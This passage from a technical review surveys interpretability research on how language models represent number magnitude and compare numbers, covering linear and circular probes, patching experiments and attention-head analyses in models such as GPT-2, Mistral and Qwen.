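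Urrutia and colleagues tested equal matches directly in their one-layer models. The input contained the same symbol at least twice with different numbers attached, and the model had to return the latest pair. They prove that no head can do this by position alone or by content alone. Models with one rotation angle failed, but models with two angles, one fixed at zero to match content and one free to favour later positions, succeeded as long as the free angle was not too large. The two angles correspond to the match term and position term of the earlier constructions, and training can produce this form, at least on the short sequences of a toy task.

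*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of position preferences in pretrained models. Its prompts repeat one word several times with random words in between, then end with that word again. A model that followed only the latest match would predict the word after the last earlier copy. Across 5,000 random prompts per condition, the words after the other copies also had raised probabilities, and the position of the most probable one varied by model. Mistral favoured later copies. Gemma favoured middle copies when there were few and later ones when there were many. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads, favoured early copies, so a position preference doesn't require attention.

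The averages do not show whether a model blends several copies in each prompt or picks a different one from prompt to prompt. Because they come from output probabilities, they also do not show how any head scored the copies. Removing induction heads lowered the peaks more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, which is evidence that induction heads contribute to the copying, but not that they determine which copy is used. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that early tokens, which often receive attention regardless of content, may bias induction heads towards earlier copies.

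A small amount of context changes the result. In another experiment, the researchers placed five three-word episodes 200 tokens apart. The episodes shared a middle word but had different first and last words. When the prompt ended with the first two words of one episode, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the correct last word the highest probability at most positions, though often less strongly for earlier episodes. The last words of the other episodes still had smaller peaks in probability, which became more prominent when the researchers removed induction heads.

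## Number magnitude read from pretrained models by probes

In a deep model, a head computes its keys from the residual stream, so it can rank numbers by size only if the vectors at their positions contain a quantity that rises with size. A linear probe can test for one. The probe's prediction and each coordinate of a key are both linear functions of the residual stream, so $W_K$ could read any direction that the probe can read. A head that did so would have a size direction like the one the Max-of-K models learned.

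### Training and scoring a probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained such probes on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model for the sum of two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, which had equally many digits (from 2 to 10). In every layer they recorded the vector $h$ at the last digit of each number. They then chose weights $w$ and a constant $w_0$ to minimise

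$$\sum_n \big(\log_2 x_n - h_n \cdot w - w_0\big)^2 + \lambda\,|w|^2$$

where $x_n$ is the true number in example $n$. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of its training data. The logarithm stops the largest numbers from dominating the error. An error of 1 means that the estimate is off by a factor of two, whether the number is 50 or 5 billion.

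The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\log_2 x$ that the probe accounts for on held-out problems. A high $R^2$ is easy to get when the numbers span many orders of magnitude. Suppose a probe could read only a number's digit count and always guessed the average for that length. If lengths from 2 to 10 were equally common, its $R^2$ would be about 0.99, although its typical error would be a factor of 1.8. Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the estimate fell within 1% of the true number, a much stricter test.

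### Controls

A linear probe with more weights than examples can fit any set of targets. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted a probe to 26 numbers in models whose states have 4,096 dimensions, and $R^2$ was 1.0 in every layer. The probe would have fitted random targets equally well, so the score is not evidence of how the models represent size.

Zhu and colleagues controlled for a subtler shortcut, the length of the number. For each problem they drew a random number $c$ with as many digits as $a$ and $b$, and trained a probe to predict $c$ from the same states. The prompt never mentions $c$, so this probe can use only the prompt's length and format. Its error was consistently larger than that of the probes for $a$ and $b$. Before $b$ appears in the prompt, probes for $b$ did about as badly as probes for $c$.

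This control shows that the probe reads the number, but the direction it finds might work only for one kind of prompt. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained one set of probes on synthetic arithmetic prompts and another on natural text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on natural text worked on both kinds of input, but those trained on synthetic prompts did not transfer to natural text. A probe trained only on a template is therefore poor evidence of what an attention head would read from ordinary text.

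### A rough value in every layer

Zhu and colleagues' probes had a high $R^2$ in every layer of all three models, but fewer than half of their estimates were within 1% of the true number. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, estimates for numbers of the same length were nearly identical, so the probe recovered little more than the digit count. By layer 10 the estimates were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. Small nonlinear networks did no better as probes, which suggests that a nonlinear readout would not have recovered much more from the same states.

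Zhu and colleagues then used two interventions to test whether Mistral-7B uses these states when it adds four-digit numbers. The first was activation patching. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the state at one digit with the state at the same position from a run where the first number was 9999. Patching the 6 gave 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. The state at that position also contained the value of the number so far (56 in the original run, 99 in the other), but the patch changed only that digit. The model therefore seems to use the digits separately when adding, and the running value that the probe reads may play little part.

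Their second intervention pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction for the model's answer, at the last token of the prompt and at each token generated after it. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in 73% of cases, far more often than a baseline that scaled the state without changing its direction. However, any increase counted as a success. On 2936 + 3519, for example, the push changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. The results are evidence that a direction for the size of the answer affects the output, but they don't show that a head uses the size of the input numbers to choose between them.

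### Decimals and scientific notation on one scale

The probe would be more useful to a head if it gave the same reading for a number regardless of how the number is written. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested this with questions such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" They trained ridge probes on the last token of each numeral in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using numbers of 2 to 9 digits.

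In Mistral-7B, a single probe trained on both notations reached an $R^2$ above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3%. On 5,000 numbers from scientific papers, $R^2$ fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces.

They attribute the precision on synthetic questions partly to overfitting to the prompt format. A probe trained only on decimals reached an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. The mixed probe found a direction shared by both notations, but training on one notation doesn't distinguish it from others that fit that notation equally well. A head that learned from only one notation could have the same problem.

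Yuchi and colleagues also used the probe's readings of two numbers to decide which was larger. Accuracy fell when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other. When their $\log_2$ ratio was below 0.2, a difference of less than about 15%, the comparison was no better than chance.

Yuchi and colleagues trained one probe to predict $\log_2(a/b)$ from the state at the end of the question, and a second to classify which number was larger. For every model, the log-ratio probe was more accurate than comparing separate readings of $a$ and $b$. The classifier performed similarly to the log-ratio probe in three models and much better on close numbers in the other four.

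The comparison could be happening in the probe rather than in the models. If the final state contains $\log_2 a$ along one direction and $\log_2 b$ along another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other. Better results for close numbers are stronger evidence that the models make the comparison, because subtracting two noisy readings would not produce them. Yuchi and colleagues presume that the four models with the strongest classifiers make the comparison internally.

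### What the models answer

Asked the same questions with one worked example, the models did far worse than the classifiers:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct classifications by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
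| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of questions correctly, and its errors were mostly on numbers close in value. The small models compared numbers accurately when both used the same notation.

Some of the gap comes from how the models responded to the worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which was the position of the correct answer in the example. After Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always named the first. More examples helped every model, but with five examples the small models were still near chance when the $\log_2$ ratio was below 0.1. The probes also had the advantage of training on 8,000 problems.

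Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to answer these questions, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. So making the comparison easier to read from a model's states can help the model learn to answer. They acknowledge that they did not intervene on the states during inference, so the experiment does not show what the original models used to answer.

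### Digit circles

A high $R^2$ for $\log_2 x$ is also compatible with a model that represents each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its errors are exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. If the model stored only a noisy estimate of each number's size, its answers would be slightly above or below the right one.

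The model's comparison errors also look digit-based. Levy and Geva had it compare numbers that differ in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If a head ranked keys by a noisy estimate of their size, it would be much more accurate on hundreds than on units.

To look for the digits, Levy and Geva trained probes that map a digit $t$ to a point on a circle:

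$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\Big)$$

Each digit of the number had its own probe. On held-out numbers below 2,000, the probes recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of 2,000 points was correct less than 1% of the time.

Levy and Geva then rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, which for the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. When asked for the number plus zero, the model gave exactly the intended result in 10% to 15% of cases, and in about half of cases the changed digit was within one of the intended value. A comparable edit along a linear value direction worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore have some causal effect, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also represent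 the number in other ways.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of integers are. The ratings combined numerical distance on a logarithmic scale with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 100 is closer to 900 than 199 is to 200.

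### Waves that identify a number

Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, so each number's embedding can be studied before any layer acts on it. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared several probes on number embeddings from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 model families. A probe built from sine and cosine waves of many periods identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in most models, and did better than regression on the number or its logarithm. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. OLMo 2 32B lacked the wave pattern but still made almost no errors in addition and subtraction.

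Waves of different periods can together identify a number. A wave of period 10 gives the last digit, and waves of other periods narrow down the rest. The probe scores each candidate number $i$ with a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the embedding and one from the waves evaluated at $i$. An attention score is also a dot product of two vectors, and the probe's 100 dimensions are comparable to a head's, so a head could use these waves to find a key with exactly the same value as its query. This matching would not put the other keys in order.

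Periodic patterns in number embeddings do not guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined, and in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM trained on the same text as a transformer had a stronger period-10 component, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85% of the way from chance to perfect.

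Their explanation is that other variation can hide a periodic component. Suppose the embedding is one number, $Ar + Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest, so that 47 has $r = 7$ and $m = 4$. The strength of the period-10 component depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, numbers cluster by last digit. With $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, 47 and 38 both have the embedding 11, so the probe cannot separate them. The information a head could read depends on how all the embeddings are arranged, which a list of periods does not describe.

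### A rising direction inside a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine waves and a straight line in one formula. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they model the state for a number $a$ as a generalised helix:

$$h(a) \approx a\,u + \sum_{T} \Big(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,v_T + \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,v'_T\Big), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

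where $u$ and the $v$'s are fixed vectors. The states lie on a curve, much as a person on a spiral staircase goes round and round while climbing. But if $u$ is not a combination of the other vectors, there is a direction $w$ for which $w \cdot u = 1$ and $w \cdot v_T = w \cdot v'_T = 0$. Along that direction everything cancels except the number:

$$h(a) \cdot w = a$$

A size direction and digit circles can exist in the same states, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the vectors they fitted in GPT-J are mostly orthogonal, which makes the size direction easy to separate from the circles.

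If a head separates magnitude from the periodic components imperfectly, neighbouring numbers are the first to be misordered. Suppose a head reads $a + \varepsilon \cos(\pi a)$, where the second term is a leak from the wave of period 2, which is $+1$ for even numbers and $-1$ for odd ones. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the head reads 46 as 47 and 47 as 46, so it ranks them in the wrong order, though it still places both well above 30. For this wave, the head orders all integers correctly only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

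The line in GPT-J also has a limited range. The direction in which the states vary most is roughly linear in $a$ for numbers up to 99, but it had a sharp break at 100 when Kantamneni and Tegmark included numbers up to 360. To see which parts of the helix the model uses for addition, they patched fitted states into it and measured how much each patch raised the score of the right answer. Patching the full original state raised the score by 8.3 points, the helix by 7.2, and the circles without the line by 6.8, so addition depends mainly on the circles. None of their tasks was a size comparison, which would need something like the line.

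### Logarithmic or even spacing

A direction that encodes number size could space numbers evenly or put large ones closer together. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the gaps between groups of numbers around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and fitted the ratio $\beta$ of each gap to the one before. Even spacing gives $\beta = 10$, because each gap is ten times the last, and logarithmic spacing gives $\beta = 1$, because the gaps are equal.

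They projected the states onto one dimension in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction of greatest variation without being told the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) picks a direction that varies together with the numbers. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the PCA projection puts all the numbers in the right order:

| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | $\beta$, PCA | $\beta$, PLS |
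|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.9 |

PCA gives a spacing of numbers that is close to logarithmic or more compressed, while PLS gives more even spacing because it is fitted to a target that favors it. A probe trained on a particular scale may likewise find a direction that fits that scale even if most of the variation follows a different one.

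Length is a confounder here too. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis on random letter strings with as many tokens as the numbers, treating each string as a base-26 number. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Pythia and Mistral, so much of the order in those two models could come from token count. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation was only 0.45.

Cacioli compared distances between the states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In every layer of the later half of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, differences in the logarithm predicted these distances better than differences in the numbers themselves did. The logarithm also explained far more of the pattern than digit count did. The logarithm was also the better predictor in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B. These results come from a single independent researcher, but Cacioli registered the main hypotheses before collecting data.

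Cacioli misreads Zhu and colleagues as having found linear rather than logarithmic spacing. Their probes predicted only $\log_2 x$, and "linearly" in their title refers to the probe. Their result agrees with logarithmic spacing, but they did not test it against linear spacing.

A clear geometric pattern may have little effect on how a model compares numbers. When Cacioli moved the state along the size direction in an early layer of Llama, the model's choice between two quantities shifted by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as for random directions. In the layer with the clearest logarithmic pattern, the effect was 1.2 times that of random directions. The size direction came from the probe that fits 26 numbers perfectly, so a better-determined direction might give a different result.

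### How finely a head could rank numbers

Suppose a head reads $\log_2 x$ from each key and multiplies it by a constant $c$. The ratio of the attention weights on two numbers $a$ and $b$ is then

$$e^{\,c \log_2 (a/b)} = \Big(\frac{a}{b}\Big)^{c / \ln 2}$$

so only the ratio of the numbers matters. At $c = 5$, 1,000 gets 148 times the weight of 500, but 580 gets only 1.13 times the weight of 570. To give adjacent numbers near 47 the step of about 1.24 points that the Max-of-K heads learned, the head would need $c = 40$. It would then also separate 1 from 2 by 40 points, far more than it needs.

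A larger $c$ sharpens the choice, but it multiplies errors in the reading by the same amount. Yuchi and colleagues' numbers vary so widely that an $R^2$ of 0.998 still allows a typical error of about 0.34 on the $\log_2$ scale. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with that size, the larger number would have the higher reading this often:

| Numbers | $\log_2$ ratio | Larger number reads higher | Weight ratio at $c = 5$, without errors |
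|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | 3.32 | almost always | 16 million |
| 500 and 1,000 | 1.00 | 98% | 148 |
| 500 and 575 | 0.20 | 66% | 2.7 |
| 570 and 580 | 0.03 | 52% | 1.13 |

A head with these readings could tell thousands from hundreds but could not reliably order nearby numbers. Raising $c$ to 200 would make it attend strongly to either 570 or 580, but it would pick the wrong one almost half the time. If the typical error were only 0.005, the readings would order 570 and 580 correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and a large $c$ would then put nearly all the attention on the correct one.

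The calculation roughly matches the measured comparisons, although Yuchi and colleagues' probes did somewhat worse near 0.2. It fits less well with the median error of 2.3%, which is only 0.03 on the $\log_2$ scale. Either a minority of the errors are much larger than the median, or the readings from most models are noisier than those from Mistral-7B. A probe's error also measures only how well that probe reads the state. A trained head learns from far more text and might find a cleaner direction, or combine a coarse size reading with exact digits. The available probes don't show that any head does this.

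### Numbers split into several tokens

Everything so far assumes that each number has one key that reflects its whole value. Llama 3 meets this condition for integers up to 999 by giving each a single token, but LLaMA-2 and Mistral give each digit its own token. The key at the 5 in 580 cannot depend on the digits that follow, so it is the same whether the number is 58 or 5 million. Earlier attention layers have to combine the digits at the last digit's position before a later head can rank whole numbers.

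Models build up a number's value step by step as they read it. Zhu and colleagues trained probes at each digit of eight-digit numbers. In 12345678, for example, the probe at the 3 could read 123. As the number grew longer, the share of estimates within 1% of the true value fell, while $R^2$ stayed about the same. Llama 1B splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, and Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover each of these tokens from the last one. They recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

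Running values can make a head that follows the next-larger rule attend to the wrong number. The three digits of 512 have keys for 5, 51 and 512. If the query is 50 and the list contains 512 and 60, the smallest key above 50 is the partial value 51, so the head attends to the middle digit of 512 instead of to 60. The model can't mark that key as partial, because the next digit isn't available at that position. A head that attends to the maximum doesn't make this error, since a partial value is never larger than the whole number.

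A head could avoid the problem by attending to the token after the number, such as a comma, which marks the number as complete. Zhu and colleagues found that a number's value remains readable at later positions. But in their addition problems, patching the tokens between the numbers had almost no effect on the answer, so the model did not seem to use those copies.

Scientific notation delays the value further because the exponent comes last. Until the exponent appears, $5.7 \times 10^2$ looks like 5.7. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes read these numerals most accurately near the top of the network, which they presume is too late for the model to use the value in its answer.

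## Causal tests of where pretrained models compare numbers

Even when probes can read the sizes of numbers, an attention head might not use those sizes to rank keys. It may instead copy a number to another position, where an MLP compares it. Patching experiments can distinguish these two cases. Researchers traced a size comparison to MLPs in GPT-2 small and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention scores compare two counts directly.

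### Copying the start year in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability of the later years exceeded that of all other years by 81.7 percentage points on average. The probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because GPT-2 learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

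To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes along a chosen route and leaves all other routes alone. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 then does so for years above 01, so the model puts more probability on wrong answers.

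The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects on the output. These MLPs work at the last position, so attention has to bring the start year there. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 do this by attending from the last token to the start year's last two digits. Their output raises the score of that two-digit token more than any other in the vocabulary. For 1732 that token is "32", which is a wrong answer, so the heads copy the start year and the MLPs do the comparison.

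MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above the start year. MLP 11 does something similar but favours roughly the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 mostly marks the start year itself and acts through the later MLPs, as the loss of performance shows when Hanna and colleagues patched each route separately:

| MLP | Drop when its direct route to the output is patched | Drop when its route through later MLPs is patched |
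|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it has only the direct route.

They then tested all the identified routes at once, giving those routes the real sentence and the rest of the model the version ending in 01. The probability difference was still 72.7 points. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6 points, so the model favoured years at or before the start.

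### How neurons add up to a threshold

No single neuron in MLP 10 can compute "greater than". A neuron has a fixed set of effects on the output scores, and its activation only scales them up or down, but the correct pattern of scores has a different shape for each start year.

A sum of neurons can produce such a pattern. For example, three hypothetical neurons might switch on when the start year is above 20, 40 and 60, respectively, and each lower the score of every year up to its own threshold by 4 points. For a start year of 45, the first two are on, so years up to 20 lose 8 points, years 21 to 40 lose 4, and later years lose nothing. The cutoff falls at 40 instead of 45, and more neurons would place it more precisely. The real neurons are less regular, but they combine in a similar way. The ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons together produce an imperfect version of "greater than",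 and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

Hanna and colleagues also looked for an ordered representation of the year and found one in the input to the MLPs. When this input is plotted along its two main directions, the start years run clockwise from low to high. But removing those directions hardly changed the model's performance, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. The MLPs must therefore use more than the visible ordering.

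The circuit also operates in sentences where it gives wrong answers. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for the two digits, GPT-2 still predicts later years through the same heads and MLPs. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", GPT-2 uses different components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLPs contain a general comparison or a lookup table of memorised years.

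### Does the score depend on the year?

In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues tested the heads' queries and keys separately from their values. Patching the values destroyed the circuit's performance. Patching the queries and keys reduced it by 15%, so the attention scores depend somewhat on the year. One head's attention to the start year varies with the year but does not rise steadily as the number increases. Attention is rather low for years ending in 01, which may account for much of the 15% drop, because the replacement queries and keys come from those years.

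That irregular variation is poor evidence of a comparison, and the task gives a head little to compare. The start year is the only two-digit number in the sentence that matters. The numbers it must be compared with, 00 to 99, are possible outputs and have no keys. A head following the next-larger rule needs several candidate numbers in the context, so the experiment could not have found such a head even if GPT-2 had one.

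Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked inside three of the seven heads: 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. They included the bias terms in the matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ and applied a singular value decomposition, as Gross and colleagues did with the Max-of-K models. Here it gives 64 terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\,(x_i \cdot u_n)(x_j \cdot v_n)$$

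Each term has one direction $u_n$ on the query side and one direction $v_n$ on the key side. Ahmad and colleagues then trained a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each term in the model's components. Training kept the masked model's predictions close to the original's while pushing as many mask values as possible towards zero. These are some of the terms that favour the start-year token:

| Head | Term | Average score for the start-year token | Prompts where that token scores highest | Mask value |
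|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 31 | 7.1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 3 | 4.8 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 26 | 1.9 | 91% | 0.00003 |
| 6.9 | 2 | 10.7 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | 7 | 4.3 | 83% | 0.000007 |

Terms 26 and 7 pick out the right token in most prompts, but the mask removes them. A direction can therefore identify the start year even if that direction isn't necessary to the model. In head 5.5, one term gives the start year an average score of 19.1, the highest in the three heads.

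Ahmad and colleagues describe head 6.9 as carrying out numerical discrimination and comparing operands. Their figures support a narrower claim, that the head uses a few directions to locate the start-year token. Testing whether it compares numbers would require plotting $x_j \cdot v_n$ against the year to see whether it rises, but they report averages instead. The scores vary between prompts (the standard deviation for term 2 of head 6.9 is 2.9), but the cause could be the year, the noun or the century.

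The masks also fit this task loosely. The masked model's exact-match score was 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on two tasks about names and pronouns, though exact match is a harsh test here because many end years are valid. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of each direction.

### Finding the larger of two numbers in Qwen

In a later study, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) put both numbers in the prompt so that a head could compare them. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to complete "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" after one worked example. The model answers correctly for every ordered pair of different two-digit numbers. It reads numbers digit by digit and compares them at the second number's last digit, the first position where both are complete.

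The patches use pairs of prompts. The first prompt has the numbers 99 and 61, and the answer is 99. The second has 12 in place of 99, and the answer is 61. Hindupur and colleagues ran the second prompt and inserted part of the state from the first. When the patch works, the model answers 12, not 99. The patched state therefore encodes the position of the larger number, and later layers copy whatever number is at that position in the current prompt.

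Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is here the share of patches after which the model names the smaller number, as 12 in the example. Hindupur and colleagues measured it on 400 test cases. The steps run as follows:

1. By layer 13 (counting from 0), the state at the first number contains its size along one direction. The states as a whole lie on a curve, but patching along this single direction is enough to change the answer. The reading rises roughly with the logarithm of the number.
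2. In layer 14, head 14 attends from the second number back to the first and copies the size there, writing it along a new direction $v_1$.
3. The second number's size already lies at that position along another direction, $v_2$. Adding the two gives a state that spans a plane.
4. Neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 compare the two sizes.
5. The result, which number is larger, ends up along a single direction after layer 15.

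### Why the copy needs its own direction

After step 3, the relevant part of the state is

$$x = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert them to positions along the two directions. If the head had written the first number along the second number's direction, the sum would lose the order. The pairs 60, 10 and 10, 60 would give the same total. In Qwen the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.08, so the pairs land at different points in the plane. A straight line can then separate the pairs with a larger first number from those with a larger second number.

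A neuron whose input weights $w$ satisfy $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $w \cdot v_2 = -1$ would receive the difference $f_1(y_1) - f_2(y_2)$ directly. This subtraction works in an MLP, although it fails in an attention score.

Qwen's neurons compare the numbers less directly, in two stages. Hindupur and colleagues found that twelve of nearly 38,000 neurons matter for both kinds of patch, six in each of the two MLPs. The layer 14 neurons work on limited regions of the plane. One compares the numbers only if they fall within a certain range, and another responds to the range without comparing them. The layer 15 neurons combine these partial results, and some respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. Freezing all twelve at their unpatched values significantly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

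### Patching results

The table gives the IIA for the complete two-digit answer. The columns differ in which of the two numbers changes between the prompts:

| Part of the state replaced | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| one direction at the first number, after layer 13 | 0.94 | – |
| $v_1$ in the output of head 14 | 0.46 | 0 |
| $v_2$ at the second number, after layer 13 | 0 | 0.79 |
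| $v_1$ and $v_2$ as separate patches | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| the plane, before the layer 14 MLP | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| the entire state after layer 14 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| the comparison direction after layer 15 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Patching the first number's direction has no effect when only the second number has changed, and patching the second number's direction has no effect when only the first has changed, so each direction is specific to its own number.

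Head 14 carries only part of the information about the first number's size. Patching $v_1$ in that head's output gives 0.46, but patching the same direction in the residual stream just before the MLP gives 0.71. Other components probably write some of this information along the same direction.

The IIA for the entire state is 0.12 because that state also contains the last digit of the number in the other prompt, so the model often produces a mixture. With 89 replaced by 52, for example, it answered 59. The IIA is 0.99 when only the first digit is counted. More strangely, replacing the entire state at the first number after layer 13 almost never works (0.07 even on the first digit), although replacing one direction within that state gives 0.94. The rest of the state presumably interferes with the patch.

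The last row has a lower figure in the second column because Hindupur and colleagues fitted the direction on cases where the first number changed, then reused it for the second column. A direction that worked equally well in both columns would be a cleaner "which is larger" signal.

Several of these directions come from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the predicted answer. The search can find a direction that forces the answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. With 16 fitting examples, one fit scored 1.00 on its own examples and 0.69 on new ones, so Hindupur and colleagues used 128. When they refitted the first number's direction from a different starting point, they got almost the same direction. The neurons and the head they found are further evidence that doesn't depend on the search.

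They claim only that these parts are sufficient to change the answer. The model may have other ways of finding the maximum, so removing the parts might leave its answers unchanged. The numbers they tested were also at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so these tests don't show how Qwen orders numbers like 46 and 47.

According to Hindupur and colleagues, El-Shangiti and colleagues (2025) found a linear subspace for numeric properties that causally affects a model's answers. That study did not trace how the model compares the values in the subspace. If patching a size direction changes the answer, the comparison could happen in an attention score, an MLP or both.

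### Whether head 14 compares

At the second number's position, head 14 could compare the two numbers, because its query could contain the second number's size and its key could contain the first's. If the head attended to the first number only when that number was larger, it would make the comparison in one step.

Head 14 attends to the first number regardless of its value. Hindupur and colleagues plotted this attention for each value of the first number, averaged over many second numbers. The averaging could hide some comparisons, but not a "larger than" rule. Under that rule, average attention would climb from near zero to near one, because a first number of 12 is rarely the larger of the two and a first number of 95 nearly always is. The plotted attention is flat, which makes the rule very unlikely. The number's size passes through the head's value vector and hardly affects its attention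 score.

The capacity to compare was there. Suppose that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turned each number into an angle of one degree per unit, and that the head had the score

$$s = 30 \sin(y_1 - y_2)$$

which takes only two coordinates. If some other token always scored 0, a first number 10 larger than the second would score 5.2 and get 99.5% of the attention. A first number 10 smaller would get 0.5%. Two-digit numbers differ by at most 89, so the sine never turns back. This head would handle every pair in the experiment. Training produced something else, at least in the pathway that Hindupur and colleagues found.

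### Three numbers and a head that finds the answer

With three numbers, the model repeats the procedure at each position. At the second number, it works out whether that number is larger than the first. At the third number, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 bring in the sizes of the first two, and the three sizes span a three-dimensional space. MLP neurons then work out whether the third number is the largest so far. The result at each position is an on/off flag stored along one direction.

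At the last token, head 27 of layer 20 in the pretrained model attends to the position of the answer, which is the largest number. Its scores could pick out the maximum in two ways. Its keys might contain the numbers' sizes and rank them, as in the trained Max-of-K models, or they might contain only the flags.

Flags are enough if the head also prefers later positions. In 12, 47, 30, the first two numbers were each the largest so far when they appeared, and the third was not. The latest flag that is on therefore belongs to 47, the maximum. The same holds for any list of different numbers, because nothing after the maximum can set a new record:

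| List | Largest so far? | Latest "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 30 | yes, yes, no | 47 |
| 12, 30, 47 | yes, yes, yes | 47 |
| 47, 12, 30 | yes, no, no | 47 |

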